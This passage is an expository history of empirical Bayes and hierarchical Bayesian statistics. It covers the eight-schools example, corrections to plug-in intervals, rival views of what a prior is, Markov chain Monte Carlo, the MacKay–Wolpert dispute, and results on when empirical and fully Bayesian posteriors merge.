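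The hierarchical analysis accounts for other between-school variances that fit nearly as well as zero. The next table shows this for school A, which had the largest estimate, 28. The second column gives the marginal likelihood of each between-school standard deviation relative to zero, averaged over M with a flat hyperprior.

| Between-school standard deviation | Relative marginal likelihood | Posterior mean for school A | Posterior standard deviation |
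|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 9.9 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 14.2 | 9.2 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 18.2 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 21.0 | 12.4 |

The data support a standard deviation of 5 points nearly as well as zero, and 10 points is still plausible. If all these standard deviations are equally probable beforehand, about four fifths of the posterior probability lies below 10 points. Averaging over them gives school A a mean of about 11 and a variance of about 69. Of this variance, 55 is the average of the variances in the rows and 14 is the variance of the row means. The plug-in variance is only 17 because it omits the second part and uses 17 instead of 55 for the first.

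The table below gives the estimates for all eight schools, with posterior standard deviations in brackets. Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima calculated the first hierarchical column in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009), using a flat hyperprior on the between-school standard deviation. The last column comes from *Rgbp* (2016), in which Tak, Kelly and Morris used a flat hyperprior on the variance instead.

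| School | Estimate | Standard error | Plug-in | Flat on standard deviation | Flat on variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 7.7 | 11 (8) | 15.0 (10.6) |
| B | 8 | 10 | 7.7 | 7 (6) | 8.1 (7.8) |
| C | −3 | 16 | 7.7 | 6 (8) | 4.7 (10.1) |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7.7 | 7 (7) | 7.6 (8.3) |
| E | −1 | 9 | 7.7 | 5 (6) | 2.7 (7.6) |
| F | 1 | 11 | 7.7 | 6 (7) | 4.6 (8.4) |
| G | 18 | 10 | 7.7 | 10 (7) | 13.5 (8.2) |
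| H | 12 | 18 | 7.7 | 8 (8) | 9.2 (10.2) |

Both hierarchical analyses pull the schools' estimates strongly together, but they keep some differences and much more uncertainty than the plug-in does. They disagree about school A by 4 points, although both hyperpriors look neutral, because a flat hyperprior on the variance gives more weight to large differences between schools than a flat one on the standard deviation. A third choice, with density proportional to 1/A for the between-school variance A, was once standard for unknown variances, but it fails here. It puts infinite weight near zero, where the marginal likelihood is not small, so the posterior collapses onto zero, as the plug-in does. With only eight schools, even a hyperprior described as vague can substantially affect the answer. Unlike the plug-in, the Bayesian analysis makes this influence visible and includes the uncertainty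 about the variance in its answer.

Simulations suggest that the gain is worth having. Gelman, Hill and Yajima generated 1,000 sets of eight schools with the same standard errors and with true effects that had a standard deviation of 5, then compared every pair of schools. Conventional tests called 7 per cent of the differences significant, and only 63 per cent of those had the right sign. At least one significant difference appeared in 47 per cent of the data sets. The hierarchical analysis declared a difference in 0.5 per cent of the comparisons, got the sign right in 89 per cent of these, and declared at least one in 5 per cent of the data sets. Tak and colleagues simulated data from their own fitted model, and their 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect between 95.9 and 96.7 per cent of the time. This checks the calculation when the model is right, but it doesn't test whether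 the effects of real programmes follow a normal distribution.

### Intervals that are too narrow

A collapse to zero like the one in Rubin's data is common with so few schools. Suppose eight schools have equal standard errors, and their true effects vary with a standard deviation half as large. The usual estimate of A (the variance of the estimates minus the error variance, or zero if that is negative) is then zero in about 41 per cent of data sets. Even if the true effects vary as much as the errors do, it is zero in about 16 per cent. More cases make this less likely, whereas more readings of a single unknown do not. With 100 schools, the 41 per cent falls to about 7 per cent.

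Plug-in intervals also fail when the estimate is not zero. Morris's 2008 comment describes a simulation that he and Cindy Christiansen had published in 1997, with 15 cases modelled on heart transplant hospitals. They measured coverage, a frequentist criterion defined as the share of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value. Four non-Bayesian procedures, which used maximum likelihood and related methods, produced intervals intended to have 95 per cent coverage, but their actual coverage was between 60 and 90 per cent. Two Bayesian procedures derived from hierarchical models reached or nearly reached 95 per cent.

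Morris had published a repair in 1983. With a normal prior, the posterior mean is the reading minus B times its distance from the group mean. If the estimate of B has variance v, the posterior mean inherits an extra variance of v times that distance squared. Morris added this to the plug-in variance, together with a small term for the error in the group mean. When all cases have the same error variance V, his formula is

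V(1 − (k − 1)B̂/k) + v(xᵢ − x̄)², with v = 2B̂²/(k − 3)

where x̄ is the average of the k readings. Take ten cases with V = 1 and an estimated B of 0.5. The plug-in variance is 0.5 for every case. Morris's variance is 0.55 for a case at the group mean and 0.84 for one that lies 2 away from it, so the 95 per cent interval for the latter widens from ±1.39 to ±1.79. The cases that shrink furthest, like Clemente, gain most in width, because an error in B matters most for them.

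For the 18 batters, Morris's 95 per cent intervals contained all the later averages and were 37 per cent shorter than the conventional ones, which contained 17. Morris's interval for Munson ran from 0.152 to 0.320 and included his later average (0.318 in Morris's figures), while the conventional interval, from 0.046 to 0.304, did not.

A trustworthy variance also lets a statistician answer questions that a point estimate cannot. Morris asked whether Ty Cobb, whose career average of 0.367 was then the highest on record, had ever been a "true" 0.400 hitter. The ensemble was Cobb's own 24 seasons, and the prior mean was a curve fitted to his career. His best season, 0.420 in 1911, shrank to 0.392, with a 34 per cent chance that his underlying ability that year was at least 0.400. Morris put the chance that Cobb reached that level in at least one season at 88 per cent, or 84 per cent with a more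 flexible curve. He calculated both figures as if the seasons were independent, although all the estimates rely on the same fitted curve and variance.

Nan Laird and Thomas Louis instead used the bootstrap in *Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals Based on Bootstrap Samples* (1987). The bootstrap measures how unreliable an estimate is by recomputing it on artificial data. The statistician draws new unknowns and new readings from the estimated prior, estimates the prior again from each artificial data set, and averages the posteriors for the real reading under all these estimates. The average is wider than the plug-in posterior and may also have a different shape. The method is weak when the original estimate of A is zero, because it then generates artificial schools with no true differences, which is the assumption in doubt.

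In 1989, Robert Kass and Duane Steffey extended Morris's kind of correction to a broad class of hierarchical models. For one hyperparameter, they add a term to the plug-in variance: the squared rate at which the posterior mean changes with the hyperparameter, multiplied by the variance of the hyperparameter's estimate. This needs only quantities calculated at the best-fitting value, so it avoided the heavy computation that averaging over hyperparameters then required. But it assumes that the marginal likelihood has a smooth peak at that value. For the eight schools, the marginal likelihood is highest at the edge of the hyperparameter's possible range, so the approximation breaks down.

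Polson and colleagues regard all such corrections as an admission that hierarchical Bayes was the right approach all along. The corrections do restore the term that the plug-in method drops, and Morris got the idea for his from Bayesian formulas, but he judged success by a different standard.

### Morris's reply

Morris defined empirical Bayes by the priors it allows and left open how the statistician draws inferences from them. The statistician names a class of possible priors and looks for a procedure that performs well whichever one is true. This is standard Bayesian inference if the class contains a single prior, and frequentist inference if it contains every point prior, because doing well for all point priors means doing well for every fixed value of the unknown. The class of normal priors with unknown M and A lies between these extremes.

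On this definition, a hyperprior is one permissible way to construct a procedure. Morris said that the dispute between Bayesians and frequentists remained unresolved, and that some might argue for "Bayesian empirical Bayes". A procedure is judged by its average performance over both the data and the unknowns. It need not match any prior, so Deely and Lindley's finding does not count against it.

In this sense, an interval with 95 per cent confidence must contain the unknown at least 95 per cent of the time under every prior in the class. Morris had mathematical and numerical evidence that his intervals did so, but no complete proof. They do not meet the stricter frequentist standard, which requires that coverage for each fixed set of unknowns. The failure is serious when there are many cases. If 99 of 100 players had identical ability and the other was better by ten standard errors, the interval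 for that player would almost always miss. Morris replied that this is very unlikely if the players' abilities come from one normal distribution. That assumption allows his intervals to be shorter, so a critic who doubts it has no reason to accept them.

He had a partial answer to doubts about the normal shape. For normal readings and a normal prior, the Bayes estimate is a straight-line function of the reading, so its expected squared error depends on the true prior only through the mean M and variance A. If the true prior has the assumed mean and variance but is not normal, the expected squared error is still what the statistician would calculate under the normal prior, although a better rule may exist. The argument does not extend to intervals.

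Robbins told Morris that he wanted to keep "empirical Bayes" for methods like his own, with exchangeable cases and a prior of unknown form. Other statisticians took the term to mean plugging in estimates, the practice that Morris was trying to correct, and Morris began to use it more sparingly. Efron kept the term, but warned in 2010 that acting as if there were infinitely many past cases can lead to "a certain reckless optimism". He also conceded that empirical Bayes had "yet to form into a coherent theory". Gelman replied in print that the theory already existed, because Lindley and Smith and their successors had made empirical Bayes part of hierarchical Bayes.

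Morris's framework has a problem similar to choosing a hyperprior, since somebody must choose the class of priors. He warned that adding a new product's success rate to the 18 batters, or even a pitcher's batting average, would probably make all the estimates worse. The class has to include priors under which the true values are likely, and he thought the marginal distribution of the data could help the statistician judge whether it does.

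## What counts as a prior: belief, frequency or part of the model, 1971 to 2023

Morris thought the data could help a statistician judge whether a class of priors was suitable. Lindley held that a statistician should use data to update a prior, never to choose it. Both can be right, because Morris used "prior" for the distribution of true values across many cases, and Lindley used it for one person's opinion.

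In a letter to *The American Statistician*, *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (1971), I. J. Good listed eleven questions that divide Bayesians, such as whether physical probabilities exist and whether the parameters of a prior may have distributions of their own. Multiplying the numbers of possible answers gave 46,656 kinds of Bayesian. Good left out the mathematician Richard von Mises, who would use Bayes' rule only when the prior was a physical distribution known from a large sample. Robbins's priors are similar to the ones von Mises accepted.

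### An opinion

Lindley held that a prior describes what a particular person, usually the statistician's client, thinks given what that person knows. He considered it stupid to ask for an appropriate prior for the variance σ² of a normal distribution, because σ is only a Greek letter. A statistician can, however, sensibly ask a doctor how much blood pressure varies among healthy middle-aged men in England.

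An opinion of this kind can be wrong because it conflicts with the person's other opinions. In a version of Lindley's own example, a doctor says that a test comes out positive with probability 0.7 if a patient has a disease and 0.4 if not, and that a positive result would make the probability of disease 0.5. These figures imply a prior of 0.36, and therefore a probability of 0.22 after a negative result. If the doctor gives 0.3 for that last probability, at least one of the four numbers has to change, but coherence doesn't determine which.

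Penalty scores provide another check, because patients eventually recover or don't, and a forecaster can compare predictions with outcomes. But the scores measure how well the forecaster predicts. Updating this kind of prior on data produces a posterior without showing that it was a mistake to hold the prior.

Peter Armitage, replying to Lindley in the same journal, doubted that prior opinions belong in a scientific report. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, whose 1950 study linked smoking to lung cancer, had expected air pollution to be the more likely cause. Armitage thought that quantifying this expectation and including it in the calculation would have served no purpose. Lindley's answer to this sort of objection was that opinions converge as data accumulate. That is true of smoking, but the argument is weaker where data are scarce.

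### A fact about a population

Efron tells of a physicist who knew from a sonogram that she was expecting twin boys and asked him how likely they were to be identical. Her doctor had told her that a third of twins are. Identical twins are always of the same sex and fraternal twins only half the time, so the sonogram doubles the odds that her twins are identical, from 1:2 to 1:1.

This prior does not depend on anyone's opinion. It is wrong if the doctor has misremembered the figure, or if the figure describes the wrong population (fertility treatment, for example, makes fraternal twins more common). More birth records would correct it, as more data would correct any other estimate of a proportion. Robbins estimated a prior in this same sense, but he had to do it from noisy readings of each case.

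In *Rejoinder* (2010), his reply to the discussants of the same article, Efron imagined that the doctor had seen only three sets of twins, two of them fraternal. Using the observed proportion of one third as the prior still gives the physicist a 50 per cent chance of identical twins. A uniform hyperprior on the proportion, updated with those three births, raises the chance to 57 per cent, and the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, raises it to 55. Efron thought such a calculation would be less satisfying, and asked how much respect conclusions deserve when they begin with priors "of mathematical convenience". The three answers coincide when there are millions of births, but with only three, the observed frequency is not enough and part of the prior has to come from somewhere else.

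Efron's practice followed from this. He used Bayesian analysis when there was genuine prior information and empirical Bayes for parallel cases. Otherwise he was cautious and checked by other methods. Andrew Gelman quoted this practice on his blog, in a discussion under the post *The Efron transition?*, and replied that nearly every problem he had worked on had genuine prior information, and that he considered empirical Bayes to be Bayes.

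### A convention

In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, the American statistician James Berger (2004) defends priors that come from a formal rule and are meant to add as little information as possible. He calls them objective, while conceding that no data analysis is really objective. Kass (2006) preferred the terms "reference" or "pragmatic" Bayesian, which have fewer philosophical implications. Berger doubts that anybody will find a completely coherent objective method. He thinks some well-defined problems have a best objective prior, but for others, including most hypothesis tests, he would accept an agreed convention.

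His reasons are largely practical. Regulators do not want the opinions of a drug company's scientists in the analysis of its trial. Opinions are also hard to collect. In a study of cars' fuel economy with about 3,000 unknowns, Berger's team questioned statistically trained engineers at great expense, and the engineers' priors almost never overlapped.

A conventional prior is wrong if it performs badly in repeated use. A psychiatrist named Mossman asked Berger for a 95 per cent interval for the probability that a patient who tests positive has a disease, when the prevalence and the test's error rates are estimated from small samples. Berger gave each of the three proportions a Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half a success and half a failure to each sample. He then simulated samples of 20 with a true prevalence of one half, where 90 per cent of sick people and 10 per cent of healthy people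 test positive. The intervals missed the true value 2.8 per cent of the time on one side and 2.4 per cent on the other, close to the intended 2.5 per cent on each side. A standard frequentist method missed 0.04 per cent of the time on one side and 4.4 per cent on the other.

The Jeffreys prior depends on the design of the experiment but not on its result. In Savage's example, an experimenter finds 6 red-eyed flies among 100. If the plan was to examine 100 flies, the Jeffreys prior gives a posterior mean of 0.064 for the proportion with red eyes. If the plan was to stop at the sixth red-eyed fly, the prior is different and the posterior mean is 0.060. This dependence on the plan violates the likelihood principle. Berger accepts the violation for the sake of objectivity and notes that such differences are usually tiny.

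Berger also accepts that objective methods can lead to some betting losses. For a single normal reading x with mean θ, almost any objective method gives probability one half to θ being below x. Someone who offers even odds on this will lose on average to a bettor who bets that θ is below x only when x is positive, because the bettor wins more than half of those bets whatever θ is. Berger concludes that coherence is too strict a standard for a statistician whose aim is to communicate what the data contain.

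He is less relaxed about priors that depend on the results. He thinks empirical Bayes involves an undesirable double use of the data, though often not a severe one unless samples are fairly small, and he worries more about estimated variances of zero, like the one for the eight schools. He objects more strongly to centring a vague prior on the likelihood. He finds it most questionable to adjust a prior's parameters until the answer "looks nice", and thinks anyone who does this should at least say so. He makes an exception for priors that depend only on a feature of the data whose distribution does not, at least locally, involve the unknown quantity. He admits that the casual methods can work extremely well in practice, but they come with no guarantee and need to be validated in another way.

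### A part of the model

The British statistician George Box treated the prior and the likelihood as parts of one model. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), he divided that model into a predictive part for criticising it and a posterior part for estimating the unknowns.

In the first section's example, where the prior and the instrument's errors each have variance 1, the predictive part is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. In a prior predictive check, the statistician calculates the probability, under the model, of data at least as unlikely as those observed. A reading of 2 is 1.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of a reading at least that far out is 16 per cent, which is no cause for concern. A reading of 5 is 3.5 standard deviations out, and the chance is about 1 in 2,500.

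The posterior variance doesn't show when a reading conflicts with the prior. After a reading of 5, the posterior has mean 2.5 and variance 0.5, the same variance as after any other reading, although 2.5 is far from both the prior mean and the measurement. Box (1982) argued that Bayes' rule completely solves the problem of estimation, but that criticism of the model needs a frequentist justification because a posterior is calculated on the assumption that the model is correct.

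The check accounts for how firm the prior was. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, applied it to a textbook problem with a prior mean of 2 and ten measurements averaging 4.20. They found no evidence against the prior, although 2 looks badly off for measurements with a standard deviation of only about 0.8. The prior had the weight of just a tenth of one measurement, and allowing for that, the gap was just under one standard error. They would go on to the posterior, whose mean is 4.18, only after this check.

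Lindley rejected Box's procedure. He argued that probability is comparative, so nobody should discard a model except in favour of a better one, and he likened people who criticise a model without offering an alternative to people who refuse to vote because no candidate meets their requirements. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, side with Box. They point out that physicists knew Newton's theory was in trouble before they had a replacement. They also argue that a prior can hardly record statisticians' beliefs, since most statisticians do not believe that any version of their model is exactly true. Gelman and Shalizi regard a prior as a testable assumption that also stabilises the estimates.

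Unlike Box, they prefer to simulate new data from the posterior and compare these with the actual data. Suppose that 100 readings of the same quantity average 5. A prior with mean 0 and variance 1 fails the prior predictive check by five standard deviations, but it easily passes the posterior predictive check, because the posterior mean is 4.95 and simulated averages cluster around that. The posterior check is therefore nearly useless here for catching a mistaken prior, but it correctly shows that the conclusions are usable, since a hundred readings have made the mistake harmless.

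Priors do most harm when the data are weak. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, discuss a survey of about 3,000 people in which the share of girls among the children of the most attractive parents was 8 percentage points higher than among other parents' children, with a standard error of 3.3. With a flat prior, the probability that beautiful parents have more girls is 99 per cent. But the share of girls is close to 48.5 per cent nearly everywhere, and large groups differ by about half a point at most. Under a flat prior, a difference of 30 points is as plausible as one of 0.3. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt suggest asking "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?", which an analyst can do before seeing the survey. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1 points, which they consider realistic,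 the estimated difference falls from 8 points to 0.007.

That realistic prior fails Box's check. If true differences are around 0.1 points, an estimate of 8 is 2.4 standard deviations out, which should happen less than 2 per cent of the time. Tuning the prior's variance to the survey would give a prior standard deviation of 7.3 points and an estimated difference of 6.6, which is absurd given the birth records. The 8 points are much more likely to result from selection, since the published comparison set the top category of attractiveness against the other four and the researcher could have chosen other comparisons. A failed check shows that the prior, the likelihood and the data do not fit together, but the analyst needs other knowledge to decide which of them to change.

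### Revising a prior after a failed check

Suppose the instrument reads 5, the prior fails, and the statistician looks for another. The table gives the original prior and four possible replacements.

| Prior mean | Prior variance | Chance of a reading at least as far out | Marginal likelihood | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
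| 0 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.039 | 4.55 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 24 | 0.32 | 0.048 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.035 | 4.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.399 | 5 | 0 |

A statistician who widens a prior until a reading is no longer surprising, then applies Bayes' rule as if the wide prior had been there all along, can fairly be said to be doing empirical Bayes. Lindley warned of spurious precision when someone picks a model after looking at a plot of the data and then forgets having looked. French (2026), in *Bayesian Statistics A DA Perspective*, a paper for the Royal Statistical Society's September conference, argues that all statisticians ignore some of the uncertainties in designing, managing and reporting research, and that this may have contributed to the failure of some findings to replicate. Checking the prior also produces false alarms, since a check at the usual 5 per cent level discredits a correct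 prior one time in twenty. If the original prior was correct and the reading is 3, the right estimate is 1.5, but a statistician who switches to a very wide prior will report about 3.

The objection is that a check can only rule priors out. All four replacements pass, so the check gives no reason to prefer one of them. Tuning does give a reason, but if the mean is also free, it selects the degenerate prior from the first section, shown in the last row. Someone who revises the prior by thinking about the instrument would never choose that one.

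Researchers often revise a model by adding a layer without setting a number. Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of how income affects voting in American states. The first model assumed the same effect in every state. Graphs of the survey answers showed a poor fit, so the researchers let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi. The data prompted the change, but the researchers then estimated the new quantities and their uncertainty with a hierarchical model. In a text that appears in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), Gelman also answered the charge of using the data twice. He wrote that posterior predictive checks do reuse the data, and that they therefore have little power to detect misfit in features that the model fits almost automatically.

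The right description depends on where the replacement comes from. A statistician who takes the new variance from the reading is tuning on one case, with all the faults of that method. One who goes back to the birth records, or to the people who built the instrument, has found prior information late. Often there are no such records, and the statistician can only ask what he or she would have thought before seeing the reading.

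### What one would have believed

Philosophers have a version of that question. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists counted this strongly in its favour. The American philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayes' rule seems unable to explain why. The rule says

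P(theory | shift) = P(theory) × P(shift | theory) / P(shift)

By 1915 the shift was an established fact, so its probability was 1 whether or not the theory was true. The last two terms are therefore both 1, and the probability of the theory does not change, a difficulty known as the problem of old evidence.

A common response is to start from an ur-prior, a distribution that represents a person's opinions before any evidence. The person's beliefs at a given time are the ur-prior updated on everything he or she knows by then. Under the ur-prior, the shift in Mercury's orbit is far more probable if relativity is true than if it is false, and in that sense it supports relativity however long ago astronomers discovered it. This approach also rules out the crude form of using data twice, because a reading that has already entered the person's beliefs has probability 1, and updating on it again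 changes nothing.

The idea of an ur-prior also makes some sense of an estimated prior. Lindley remarked that "prior" and "posterior" are relative terms, since today's posterior is tomorrow's prior. For one driver among the insurer's 9,461, the relevant prior is the ur-prior updated with the claims of all the other drivers. The insurer never held this prior, because all the records arrived together, but it is well defined, and an estimate from all the drivers comes very close to it.

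With a single reading, there are no other cases to help choose the prior. Suppose the statistician whose instrument read 5 now admits that the wide prior in the table, with variance 24, had always been a possibility. The reading is about 89 times as likely under the wide prior as under the original. If the statistician would have given the wide prior a probability of 1 per cent beforehand, it now has 47 per cent, and the posterior mean, averaged over both priors, is 3.6. A starting probability of 0.1 per cent gives a mean of 2.7, and 10 per cent gives 4.6. People who work with sets of priors would report the whole range. Simply switching to the wide prior gives 4.8, which is higher than all three averages.

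So the method is sound, but its result depends on an honest answer to a hypothetical question. Lindley thought people could give one. Suppose you expect a series of 0s and 1s to be exchangeable, and you notice a few long runs. You look for reasons why each result might depend on the last, and if you find some, you consider how probable they would have seemed without the data. If the 1s had appeared only at the prime-numbered positions, you would find no reasons and would accept that something extraordinary had happened. Savage was more worried about hindsight, and Berger points out that hindsight is normal, because the expert has usually seen the data by the time a statistician asks for a prior. An ur-prior also can't be checked against a record. A factory can look up its past batches, and a bettor can be held to a quoted price, but an ur-prior is an opinion the person never actually held,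 so nobody can show that it was misreported.

### Keeping the word for what comes first

Giordano concludes in *Can you use data to choose your prior?* that the answer should be no. When a statistician uses data to choose between several priors, he proposes saying instead that the statistician is fitting a larger model that contains a mixture of them. The word "prior" would then apply only to what is fixed before seeing the data. Giordano grants that this is a matter of semantics, but thinks the usage is valuable because it keeps in view the subjective decisions that every Bayesian model needs.

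For the insurer, the gamma distribution of accident rates would then be a layer of the model, as open to estimation as the average number of claims. The prior would consist of the insurer's assumptions about the gamma distribution's two parameters and the decision to use a gamma distribution. Described this way, empirical Bayes no longer sounds like cheating, because estimating a model from data is accepted practice.

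The change of name does not settle what to do with the new layer. For the eight schools, one statistician can still estimate the between-school variance as zero, and another can put a hyperprior on it. Both are fitting the same larger model, but they still disagree about whether to carry the uncertainty in the variance through to the answer. Robbins and Efron would also have reason to object, because the distribution of rates among drivers would no longer be called a prior, even though they can estimate it and Bayes' rule uses it as the prior for each driver.

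Gelman and Shalizi's practice fits the proposal least well. They revised both the prior and the likelihood of the voting model whenever it failed a check, and would have done so again. In such an analysis, it is hard to identify anything that was fixed before the data were seen.

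## When empirical and fully Bayesian answers agree, 1990 to 2025

A statistician must either estimate the hyperparameters of the distribution of accident rates or average over them, whatever the distribution is called. Until about 1990, estimating them was often the only practical choice. Averaging required integrals which, as Lindley and Smith had found, could be solved on paper only in a few convenient cases. Good's advice to treat empirical Bayes as a shortcut to the hierarchical answer made sense while that answer was so hard to compute.

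### Averaging by simulation

Markov chain Monte Carlo opened that route by replacing an integral with a long series of random draws from the posterior. Physicists at Los Alamos devised the first version in 1953, and in 1984 Stuart and Donald Geman used another, the Gibbs sampler, to restore noisy images. In 1990 Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith, Lindley's co-author, showed statisticians how widely it applied.

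Suppose there are a thousand unknowns θ with one reading each, and the variance A of their prior is uncertain. The computer starts with an arbitrary A and draws each θ from the posterior that this A implies. It then draws a new A from the hyperprior, updated on the thousand drawn values as if they were the true ones. This step is easy because the readings add no information about A once the θs are known. The computer repeats both steps thousands of times and discards the early rounds. The share of the remaining rounds in which θ₁ exceeds 1.5 estimates the probability that it does. Because A varies between rounds, the draws include the uncertainty about A that the plug-in posterior leaves out.

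By 2025, convenience was no longer a sufficient defence of empirical Bayes, because estimating the hyperparameters could be slower than a fully Bayesian analysis. *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* reports an analysis of 1,000 genes in 262 patients in which a fully Bayesian method took 14 seconds on a laptop and an empirical Bayes method took 49. In simulations with 2,000 variables, the times were 82 and 115 seconds respectively, and with 500 variables they were about equal. One reason is that the marginal likelihood in such problems is a sum over every possible subset of the variables, so maximising it requires simulation too.

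### MacKay and Wolpert

In the 1990s, neural network researchers argued about whether to estimate a prior's variance from the data or average over it. A network with large weights tends to fit the noise in its training data, so researchers penalise large weights, which amounts to giving each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and variance A. In 1992 David MacKay, a British physicist, proposed averaging over the weights and choosing the A with the highest marginal likelihood, which he called the evidence. David Wolpert, an American physicist, objected that probability theory requires averaging over A as well, and that for these networks the integral has an exact solution. He then looked for the most probable weights under the resulting formula. He also rejected the idea that the evidence provides a way to choose between priors using the data.

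MacKay replied that the exact integral was harmless and the search for the most probable weights was the problem. A simpler case shows why. Suppose a hyperprior treats all orders of magnitude of A, over some wide range, as equally probable. Averaging over A then gives k unknowns a joint prior density that is, within that range, proportional to

(Σθᵢ²)^(−k/2)

which has an enormous spike where every θ is 0. For the first section's thousand readings, which have variance 2, the evidence method estimates A as 1 and halves every reading. Averaging over A and simulating the θs gives nearly the same estimates. But the only peak of the averaged density lies at zero, so the "most probable" θs show no differences at all. If the readings have variance 5, the evidence method multiplies each by 0.8. A second peak then appears at 0.72 times each reading, but the one at zero is still higher.

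In a thousand dimensions the region under such a spike is so small that it holds almost no probability. Lindley and Smith had found a similar spike when they maximised over effects and variances together. MacKay concluded that estimating A makes predictions only slightly less accurate when the data determine many of the weights well. By the mid-1990s Radford Neal, a Canadian computer scientist, was using Markov chain simulation to average over a network's weights and hyperparameters together, which avoids both shortcuts. Both sides of the dispute had accepted the full calculation as the standard and disagreed about which approximation to it was better.

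### Weak and strong merging

Many people who estimate hyperparameters assume that with enough data the result will match that of a hierarchical analysis. In *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012) found no general proof of this and tried to supply one. They studied hyperparameter estimation with n observations that depend on a single θ.

They used two definitions of agreement. Two posteriors merge weakly if, as data accumulate, the difference between their averages of any bounded, continuous function of θ shrinks to zero. They merge strongly if the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any statement about θ shrinks to zero. Suppose one posterior puts all its probability on θ = 2, while the other is a normal curve with mean 2 and a standard deviation that falls towards zero. These merge weakly but not strongly, because the first gives the statement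 "θ is exactly 2" a probability of 1 and the second gives it 0, however much data there is.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians merge strongly if their priors assign zero probability to the same events. The theorem does not cover an empirical Bayesian, whose prior changes with every observation. Petrone and colleagues showed that an empirical Bayesian merges weakly with every Bayesian if and only if the empirical Bayes posterior concentrates on the true θ, whatever the true θ is.

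When the prior is tuned to the data, the posterior may not converge to the true parameter value even as the data grow without limit. In an example that Raghu Raj Bahadur published in 1958, the parameter θ is a whole number, and its maximum likelihood estimate grows without limit whatever the true value is. Under any fixed prior that gives every whole number some probability, the posterior still converges to the true value. But if the family of priors includes, for each whole number, a prior that puts all its weight on that number, tuning selects the one at the maximum likelihood estimate. The posterior then puts all its weight on ever larger wrong numbers.

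In better-behaved problems, there is a simple account of what the tuner's estimate does. With many readings the likelihood is a narrow spike near the true value, θ₀. The marginal likelihood is therefore roughly

(height of the prior at θ₀) × (area under the likelihood)

The second factor doesn't depend on the hyperparameters, so maximising the marginal likelihood amounts to choosing the prior with the highest density at the true value θ₀, which Petrone and colleagues call the oracle choice. If θ₀ is 2 and the prior has mean 0, its density at 2 is 0.054 for A = 1, 0.121 for A = 4 and 0.039 for A = 100. The density is highest at A = 4, the square of the distance between θ₀ and the prior mean, and the estimate of A approaches 4 as readings accumulate. By the theorem, when the oracle prior is still spread out, as it is here, the tuned posterior merges strongly with that of any Bayesian whose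 prior is positive and continuous at θ₀.

This is a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because all those Bayesians also merge with one another. As in Savage's potato example, the data have made their priors irrelevant. The theorem shows that tuning does no lasting harm in these cases. For instance, tuning only the prior mean halved the variance in the first section's single-reading example, but after 100 readings it reduces the variance only from 1/100 to 1/101.

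### When the estimated variance is zero

The argument about the prior's height also explains when tuning fails. If the fixed prior mean M happens to equal θ₀, the prior's height at θ₀ grows without limit as A shrinks, so the oracle choice is the degenerate prior at M. If x̄ is the average of n readings, the best-fitting variance is

Â = max{(x̄ − M)² − V/n, 0}

and it is 0 whenever x̄ lies within one standard error, √(V/n), of M. When θ₀ = M, the chance of this is the 68 per cent from the first section, whether there is one reading or a million. The posterior is then certain that θ equals M, while a hierarchical posterior still has a standard deviation of about one standard error. The two cannot merge strongly.

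The next table gives the chance that the estimated variance is zero when M = 0 and V = 1.

| Readings | True value 0 | True value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 62% |
| 4 | 68% | 48% |
| 16 | 68% | 16% |
| 100 | 68% | 0.003% |

The statistician doesn't know which column applies. When θ is 0.5, four readings produce false certainty about half the time. More readings don't remove the problem, because there are always possible true values one standard error from M. For such a value, a nominal 95 per cent interval misses at least 48 per cent of the time, at any sample size.

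The same thing happens in regression with Zellner's popular g-prior, in which a single number g sets how widely the prior spreads the coefficients around zero. The best-fitting g is zero whenever the F statistic, which tests whether the predictors explain anything, is 1 or less. The posterior then puts all its probability on every coefficient being zero. If none of the predictors matters, then as the sample grows the probability of this approaches 68 per cent with one predictor and 56 per cent with ten.

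### A simulated comparison

In their 2014 overview, Petrone and colleagues also compared the two approaches in a case where the variance does not collapse. They simulated readings with θ = 2 and V = 1, fixed the prior mean at 0, and tried five hyperpriors on A from the same family with different averages (the "prior guess"). The plug-in estimate of θ was 1.809 from 20 readings averaging 1.835, and 1.999 from 50 readings averaging 2.009. The last column below, calculated separately, shows what each Bayesian would think of A after learning that θ is exactly 2.

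| Prior guess for A | Estimate of θ, n = 20 | Estimate of θ, n = 50 | Average of A, n = 50 | Average of A if θ were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.683 | 1.951 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.750 | 1.974 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 1.801 | 1.993 | 3.12 | 3.14 |
| 4 | 1.805 | 1.999 | 4.01 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 1.821 | 2.005 | 9.10 | 9.14 |

The plug-in estimate is closest to that of the Bayesian whose guess was 4, the oracle value. Petrone and colleagues suggest that tuning approximates the answer of a Bayesian whose prior strongly favours the truth. The comparison uses one simulated data set at each sample size, and all the differences at n = 20 are smaller than the standard error of the average, 0.22.

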